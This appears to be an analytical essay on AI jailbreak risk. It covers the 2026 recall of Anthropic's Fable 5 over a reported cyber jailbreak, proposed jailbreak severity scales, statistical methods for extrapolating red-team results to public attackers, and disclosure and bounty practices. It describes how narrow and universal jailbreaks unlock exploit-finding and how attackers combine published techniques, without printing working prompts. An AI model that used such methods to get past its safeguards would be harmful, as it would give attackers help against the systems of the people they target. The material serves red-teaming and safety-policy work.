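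On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued over three calls that the jailbreak was too specific to pose the same risk as a broad one. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval.

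US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### The administration's case

Officials were worried about the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was the same model, so its safeguards were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. On this view, a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 could matter more than a broad jailbreak of a weaker model, and nobody could be sure how much of Fable 5's ability it would expose.

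Amazon also had a lot to lose by giving the warning, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that they imposed the controls reluctantly (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the bypass instead of dismissing it as isolated. A request to pause for a few days is not outrageous if the bypass might be more serious than it looks.

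The population argument also partly supports the administration. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, intending to reassure them. But many people can find and use a simple jailbreak. Anthropic said the recalled model was available to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users were malicious, that would be 2,000 people, and none of them would need much skill to copy this technique. This would matter a great deal if the jailbreak gave them something they couldn't get elsewhere.

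The weak point in the administration's case is its evidence. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would have been the best reason for haste. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, according to Nolan, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

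It is also unclear what officials wanted Anthropic to do. In Sacks's version, they wanted it to fix one jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published the same month by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not cover how hard a bypass is to find, which a developer can influence.

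### The case against the recall

Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its statement on 12 June, it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. During the next two weeks it checked this and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

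If that is right, it hardly matters how many people copy the jailbreak, because an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. But the comparison started from the flaws Amazon had reported, so it shows only that those answers were available elsewhere. The same technique might have got something better out of Fable 5 on harder code.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed a more direct test. People would try to exploit some code without knowing in advance what or where its flaws were. One group would use Fable 5 with the reported technique, and another would use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the first group did no better, the jailbreak gave no real advantage. This is a much better test than checking whether other models can find flaws that somebody has already found, and it addresses the factual question that both sides' arguments depend on.

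Anthropic also argued from precedent. It said every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model because of one would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is true of a rule that covers all models, but the rule described to Axios covered only models at the level of Mythos or above. It would have spared Anthropic's competitors until they caught up, and then they would have had the same problem, because none could promise a model without narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic did not object to government recalls in general, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

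Many security researchers also opposed the order, mainly because of its effect on defenders. Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that removing the model's ability to do this would make it less useful for defence. She had seen export rules cause this kind of problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Moussouris was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

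Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said the jailbreak had enabled nothing more than secure code review.

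The signatories know a lot about how defenders work and can argue from that knowledge without Amazon's findings, but they need those findings to support their claim about what the jailbreak unblocked. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the report, and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks ended on 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which Lutnick cited "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

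Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and that the model can still find the flaws. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre did think that of the old safeguards, its view counts against the recall.

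The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Her first prediction seems too strong, since Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so weakened the model for defence as she had predicted. After the model's return, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working.

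Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. No law or published standard specified how bad a jailbreak had to be before a model needed approval, or what a fix had to achieve, and the two sides had settled these questions by negotiation.

### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

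CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic outlined its own, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Both proposals rate a jailbreak on four axes, and the two sets of axes overlap a good deal.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
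|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain, measured against existing tools | Unlocks, or how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it |
| How many kinds of request does it unblock? | Breadth | Universality |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth, from one answer to long tasks by an AI agent |
| How much effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
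| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, reviewers add up the scores on the four axes, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the resulting band but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if it depended on a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

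If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however many people have the jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. Anthropic's other example, a database attack that appears in common tutorials, is CJS-0 because anyone can already look it up.

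CNAS doesn't use numbers or say how much weight each axis should have. It wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on other companies' models and judge their severity. The government would then match its response to the risk. In mild cases, the developer would patch the jailbreak. In worse cases, it might have to restrict the model to users with verified identities or cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would work even against a jailbreak that nobody could patch.

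Both proposals consider public availability, but they divide it up differently. CNAS describes a range from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. The difference between a published technique and a published prompt matters most for novices who can only paste. Anthropic gives anything public the highest score for discoverability and accounts for that difference under ease of weaponisation, which measures how much skill and effort an attacker who already has the "recipe" needs to turn it into a working attack.

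### The same jailbreak before and after posting

Imagine a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to find one common type of flaw in web software somewhat better than other public models can. It works in a single answer, usually on the first or second try, but not for any other kind of request. A trusted researcher finds it and tells only the developer. A month later, somebody else posts it as a ready-to-use prompt.

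The table gives the jailbreak's scores at both times. For simplicity, the example assumes that every axis of the CJS scale runs from 0 to 4 and that each band above zero covers four points, so a total of 5 to 8 is medium and 9 to 12 is high. The cut-offs and scores are invented for this example.

| | Held by a trusted reporter | Posted openly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
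| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| **CJS total and band** | **6, medium** | **10, high** |
| CNAS universality | One type of request | One type of request |
| CNAS depth | Single answer | Single answer |
| CNAS unlocks | Moderate | Moderate |
| CNAS diffusion | One skilled finder | Prompt published openly |

The model has the same weights and classifiers in both columns. The jailbreak is more serious only because more people can use it. A developer could therefore rate a narrow jailbreak correctly in June and decide that it could wait, but that rating could be wrong by July even if the model hasn't changed.

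The rating can also fall while the model stays the same. If another company releases a model that finds this type of flaw for anyone who asks, the capability gain and the CJS level both drop to zero, even though the prompt is still public. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Assuming no other tool could find it in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to do so then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

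The scale also shows why the two sides in June were so far apart. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon technique gave no advantage over weaker models, its capability gain was zero and it was CJS-0. If officials were right that it gave a small advantage, it might score one for capability gain, one for breadth, three for ease and four for discoverability. The total would be 9, which is high under the invented cut-offs. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore determine whether a jailbreak that everyone can copy needs no response or an urgent one.

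### Problems with the scales

Anthropic's discoverability axis is ambiguous about jailbreaks that are easy to find but that few people know. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak can fit both descriptions, and the one in Amazon's report arguably did while only Amazon, Anthropic and the government had it.

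Full marks seem more sensible here, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same jailbreak. If 50 other people are looking and each has a 5% chance of finding it in a given month, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. If each has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one finds it falls to 22%. Keeping a jailbreak confidential therefore helps much more when it is hard to find.

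Adding the scores may also understate how much posting a jailbreak raises the risk. With the invented cut-offs, going from zero to full discoverability always raises the rating by exactly one band, which means several times the risk. But when a reporter keeps a jailbreak secret and nobody else finds it, no malicious user has it. In the worked example of 200 malicious novices, about 60 could use a jailbreak once somebody posted it, and going from none to 60 is much more than a several-fold increase. A defender of the scale could reply that the rating for a private jailbreak already allows for the chance that it leaks.

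The capability axis also gives too little weight to helping novices. Anthropic says it should reflect whether the output speeds up experts in cyberattacks or helps only novices, with the top score for expert-level help. A jailbreak that let thousands of people do what any competent professional can do would therefore score low, even though public jailbreaks do much of their damage by giving unskilled people abilities they lack. In Mitchell's summary, which is a little more reassuring, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires.

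Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. That system gave companies a shared way to describe severity, but it measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or whether the affected computer is exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

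Anthropic's draft could go wrong in a similar way. It would give a jailbreak the same score on a customer-service chatbot as on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems, though the jailbroken agent could do far more damage. The draft also has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak. One would be easy enough to add, since Anthropic already mentions active use in describing its response to the most severe cases, and developers can look for it in their logs.

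Some scales leave out availability. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. The invented jailbreak would get the same score before and after somebody posted it. That suits a programme deciding how much to pay a finder, because the payment shouldn't depend on what other people do later, but it is less useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

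Resilient Cyber also objects to the scale being owned by the companies whose models are being rated. It would rather give the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is already developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to join it and extend it beyond cyberattacks, but they also distrust developers to grade jailbreaks of their own models, since a serious finding is bad publicity. They suggest allowing appeals to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

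In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would take reports from anyone, grade them all by the same standard, tell every affected company at once and publish how long each company took to fix the problem. It would also be better placed than any single developer to notice when two people had reported the same jailbreak to different companies, which is good evidence that others can find it too.

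In late November 2026, nearly five months after publishing the CJS scale, Anthropic's page still called it an early draft.

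## How can testers represent a crowd of attackers?

A developer can't let the whole public attack a model before releasing it. Testers therefore have to use a small red team's results to estimate what a much larger crowd will find after release.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a red team attacks a system for T hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If such a team finds λ universal jailbreaks per hour on average, at random times, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). A high λ would make that result unlikely, so testers can put an upper limit on λ. They usually use the rate that gives a 5% chance of finding none, which is about 3/T.

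Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. The 95% upper limit on the discovery rate is therefore 3/1,700 per hour, or about one every 570 hours. If the public then spent 100,000 equally productive hours on the system, it could find anywhere from zero to about 176 universal jailbreaks.

The red team would need to test for 300,000 hours without a find to bring that limit down to one, three times as long as the public spends. Even with an average of one find, there would be a 63% chance that somebody finds at least one. Showing that this chance is below 5% would take nearly six million hours without a find, or about 3,000 people working full-time for a year. No developer will do that, so human testing alone can't show that a crowd will probably find nothing.

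Testers can therefore find no jailbreak even when the public finds one soon afterwards. HEAL Security presented Pliny's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 as an almost immediate test of Anthropic's claim that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But even a genuine universal jailbreak that week would not have contradicted the bounty result. A thousand hours without a find are consistent with up to three finds in the next thousand, and 1,000 people could do that much testing in an hour.

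The testers in the 1,700-hour exercise did find one lesser jailbreak, a high-risk one that got the model to answer most but not all of the questions. At that rate, 100,000 hours would produce about 58 such jailbreaks, but because the estimate rests on only one, its 90% interval runs from about three to 270.

### Why the public's hours are different

These calculations depend on three doubtful assumptions: that the rate of discovery stays constant, that the public is as skilled as the red team, and that everyone works independently.

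The rate may fall once people have tried the obvious ideas, or rise as they learn how a classifier behaves. It may also depend on how long each person keeps going. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's previous classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own account. The only one found for the version that judges answers together with requests took 100 hours. If nobody could find a jailbreak in less than 100 hours, 1,000 people who each tried for 100 hours might find several, while 50,000 people who each tried for two hours would find none, even though both groups spent 100,000 hours in total. The rate also changes whenever the developer updates the safeguards, because the earlier test hours were spent on a different system.

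Differences in skill can push the true number of finds above the supposed upper limit. Suppose a bounty attracts only people who would never find a universal jailbreak, while 5% of the public's hours come from experts who need ten hours on average. The public would make 500 finds in 100,000 hours, almost three times the limit of 176. Something like this happened with the cheaper two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, which experts outside the bounty broke after everyone inside had failed. Testing can also overstate what the public would find, since hired professionals will probably find more per hour than hobbyists.

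Independence fails partly because bounty participants compete for a prize and have often promised to keep quiet, so they have little reason to help one another. People on a public forum can build on someone else's partial success. They also duplicate one another's work, so many of the 176 possible finds could be the same trick, though a novice would still need only one.

Even the number of hours is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from usage logs, using a method that Sharma and colleagues had checked against participants' own reports in the earlier contest. The lower end of the 90% interval for that contest was almost a third below the main estimate. If the true figure here were below 1,700 hours by the same proportion, the limit would rise from 176 to about 257.

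Hours may also be the wrong unit for measuring the effort of an attacker who uses software. The 1,700-hour test included about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds. A program making 100 attempts a minute would match that in 33 hours. Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare systems by high-risk finds per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.019 for the previous generation to 0.005 for the final one. This rate works for comparing similar groups of people, but a careful person's attempt is probably worth more than a random variation generated by a program.

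### Learning from attacks that nearly worked

Counting only successes doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that almost worked from one that had no chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to make forecasts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test set, then forecast how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work.

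To make the forecast, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They expect the highest scores to rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line through the top ten prompts and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If that factor were two, the results might look like this:

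| Number of prompts | How often the best one works |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

In this invented example, a red team with 1,000 prompts would have one that works 1% of the time and could easily dismiss it as a fluke. The line predicts that a crowd with 100,000 similar prompts would have one that works about a third of the time, often enough to be worth sharing.

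Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a language model had written to get instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

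Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In that test, the method correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

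A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much more informative than a range from zero to 176. The researchers also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single prompt works reliably. If 100,000 people each try a different prompt that works once in 10,000 tries, about ten of them will get an answer. A novice who copies one of those prompts will probably get a refusal, though, so this kind of success spreads less easily than a reliable jailbreak.

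The method's main weakness is that the small and large sets of prompts must come from the same source. In the experiments, one model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from the same instruction, and nobody adjusted them after a refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Their forecasts also never go beyond 1,000 times the size of their test set. The method is better suited to predicting what happens when many people try variations on known ideas than what happens when one of them has a new idea.

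### Competitions and bug bounties

A public competition brings in people a developer would never think to hire. In Gray Swan's public contest, 4,508 participants sent about 1,260 messages each, and 26% of them broke at least one model. A random group of ten participants would therefore include at least one successful attacker 95% of the time. This is a good argument for a varied red team, although some of those attackers may have broken only the weakest models.

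Competitions represent how a crowd searches for jailbreaks much better than how it shares them. Participants are rivals, so they have reason to keep a good trick to themselves until the contest ends, and organisers seldom test whether anyone else can use it. Organisers could add a second round in which novices receive the winning jailbreaks and try them on requests of their own. This would replace the guess of 30% in the worked example with a measurement. The organisers would need safe stand-ins for dangerous requests, such as the weapons-related questions Sharma and colleagues chose, whose answers would not themselves be hazardous.

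A bug bounty can run for much longer, and it gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to take them to the developer rather than to a criminal. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer also enters the criminal market and buys any jailbreak priced below what a novice might conceivably pay. The prices would also help measure how well a safeguard works, since one that takes an expert weeks to beat does little to stop a novice who can buy the jailbreak for $200. But a seller can sell the same prompt to other people, and the developer's money might encourage more people to enter the trade. The developer might also pay and get nothing, as the researchers who bought WormGPT did.

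Bounties miss people who won't accept their terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that readers of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, partly because of its non-disclosure agreement. One was very interested in the work but wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away, but those who do are probably more willing than average to publish what they find, so a population-level test needs to include them.

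Duplicate reports can help testers estimate how many jailbreaks a bounty has missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose one group finds 20 jailbreaks and another, working separately, finds 15, with five in common. The second group found a quarter of the first group's jailbreaks. If it also found a quarter of all those that exist, there are about 60, of which the two groups have found 30. The true number would be higher if some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, because both groups would tend to find the easy ones. Testers would also have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same, and somebody would have to see both groups' reports.

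### The safety case's rules for a red team

Clymer and colleagues give unusually detailed rules for making a red team at least as dangerous as the novices it represents. They combine contractors, hired for their record of evading safeguards, with members of the public in a bounty programme. Contractors get a flat wage and a bonus that depends on how much risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they get answered. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, so that the rest stay motivated. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because they might gain from a result that allows the release.

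The red team may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, research papers, social media, black markets, hired online workers and a cash budget. It also gets at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts, and begin with whichever requests seem easiest. A novice would have less choice about where to begin, because a real project requires answers in a certain order.

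Red-teamers can submit answers to a grader repeatedly, perhaps once every five minutes, and learn how each one scored. Clymer and colleagues consider penalising wrong submissions instead, since a novice who followed bad instructions would lose time. That would be more realistic only while the red-teamers don't know the answers, which they would soon learn in a long test.

A banned tester can't go on testing, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty to their results. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that only criminals would use.

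These rules let each red-teamer use what the crowd has published. But before a release, nobody outside has attacked the new model, so the team can find only old jailbreaks. The safety case therefore requires testing to continue after release. Red-teamers may search for months, and should be able to find a newly posted jailbreak as quickly as a malicious user could. Clymer and colleagues prefer this to testing at intervals, which would leave the developer guessing how much the safeguards had weakened since the last test. But continuous testing can measure the crowd's discoveries only after the crowd has made them, so the developer still has to respond before novices can do much with them.

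Another claim in the safety case is that individual red-teamers are more competent, on average, than individual novices. This is probably true, but when people share jailbreaks, the red team has to match the best person who publishes one rather than the average novice who copies it. A developer could get closer to that standard by treating the whole red team as one attacker. Its members would share notes, and a request would count as answered once any of them got an answer. The developer could then give the notes to novices and time how long they took to get the same answers.

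### Testing against what the public already knows

Testers can use the attacks a crowd has already published instead of guessing how skilled it is. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes this approach. Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows that attackers can readily jailbreak the model in ways that publicly described defences, already in use at other companies, would prevent, though meeting it doesn't show that a model is secure. The standard is a reasonable minimum because a developer can hardly claim that an attack already on a public forum was unforeseeable.

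The first version leaves out adaptive attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues deferred these powerful attacks because they are often more complex and expensive. A model could therefore pass and still be vulnerable to a technique that researchers have publicly described.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks for two of the models, which puts the upper limit at 0.3% of combinations. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The true number may well be zero, since an expert's 500 combinations also failed, but testing 1,000 combinations can't distinguish zero from 300,000.

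A private catalogue can include jailbreaks that never became public. Mozilla launched 0DIN in June 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*. The 11 old jailbreaks that Hall reported working on Fable 5 came from 0DIN's catalogue. Testing with a catalogue is fast and shows whether old problems have come back, but it misses jailbreaks that their finders have kept to themselves or sold.

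### Who should hear about a new jailbreak first?

All these methods work better if developers learn what the crowd has found, preferably before novices do. People who find jailbreaks disagree about whether to publish them or report them privately.

Some of the arguments for publishing come from phone security, where a jailbreak is software that removes the maker's restrictions from a phone. Vice reported on hackers who publicly released one for iPhones. One of them, known as Pwn20wnd, said Apple didn't know about the flaw it used, and argued that iPhones become more secure every year because Apple learns from public jailbreaks and from attacks it finds in use. A public post also reaches developers the finder can't contact, lets outsiders check a company's claims, and pressures a company that ignores private reports.

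Apple would have learned just as much from a private report, however, so Pwn20wnd's argument supports telling the company rather than publishing. The comparison is also imperfect because people generally jailbreak their own phones, while someone who jailbreaks an AI model may be planning to hurt others. The stronger argument for publishing is that some developers don't act on private reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness, but they agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They favour the compromise that software security reached after a long struggle, in which the finder tells the company, waits for a limited time, typically a few months, and then publishes. Meanwhile, the finder can tell other affected companies privately.

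| Route | Who can use it | When can the finder publish? | Can other developers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone | At once | Yes, along with everyone else |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Only with the company's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | After agreeing the timing | Yes, from the finder |
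| The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose | Anyone who passes an identity check | After a waiting period | Yes, from the clearinghouse |

People who find jailbreaks in most other companies' models have no suitable way to report them. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method that had produced it, and Google sent no acknowledgement. Google has said that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, though blocking a known class is easier than making a model robust in general.

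People who find jailbreaks also face legal risk, since trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded jailbreaks from its programme. Established testers have only a slightly easier time. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, companies listen, then dispute how serious the problem is and set their own deadlines for fixing it.

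Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear being sued. A record that a company knew about a jailbreak could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though OpenAI later retreated. The testimony makes the motive plausible but doesn't show why any particular email went unanswered. The safety team may have been small or disorganised.

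British officials have supported disclosure programmes more cautiously. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a joint post by Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute, one of Clymer's co-authors. They welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to keep safeguards effective after release. Despite the headline, they supported programmes through which the public can report jailbreaks, and left open how public those programmes should be.

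Kate S and Kirk advise developers to define what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before launching a bounty programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. The second warning matters for testers because a developer could easily cite the programme's existence as evidence of security. The useful evidence is who took part, what they found and how quickly the company fixed it.

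Companies already have some ways to share reports with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and will help only if developers respond to the reports.

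### Publishing results without publishing the attack

People who test models must also decide how much of a jailbreak collection to release. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues based this decision on the risk, after consulting industry partners and others. They published their general methods and results but withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review this material under controlled conditions. Keeping the attacks secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass this test.

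Publishing the working prompts could still help attackers, even though the techniques came from published research, practitioners and community submissions. In FAR.AI's experiment, much of the expert's advantage came from knowing which public techniques to combine, and a tested collection of prompts would give novices that knowledge. But keeping the prompts secret means most outsiders can't check whether a model did well because it was robust or because the attacks were poor.

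Individual finders can also withhold a method. In July 2026 Pliny, who normally insists on publishing, claimed to have a universal technique but did not release it. Such a claim gives novices nothing to copy, though it may encourage skilled people to look for the technique. It is also of little use to testers, who can't know whether to count the technique as a find until a developer or an independent tester confirms that it works. A developer that hasn't seen the technique can only search its logs for signs of something it may not recognise. A clearinghouse could test the technique in private and publish only the result.
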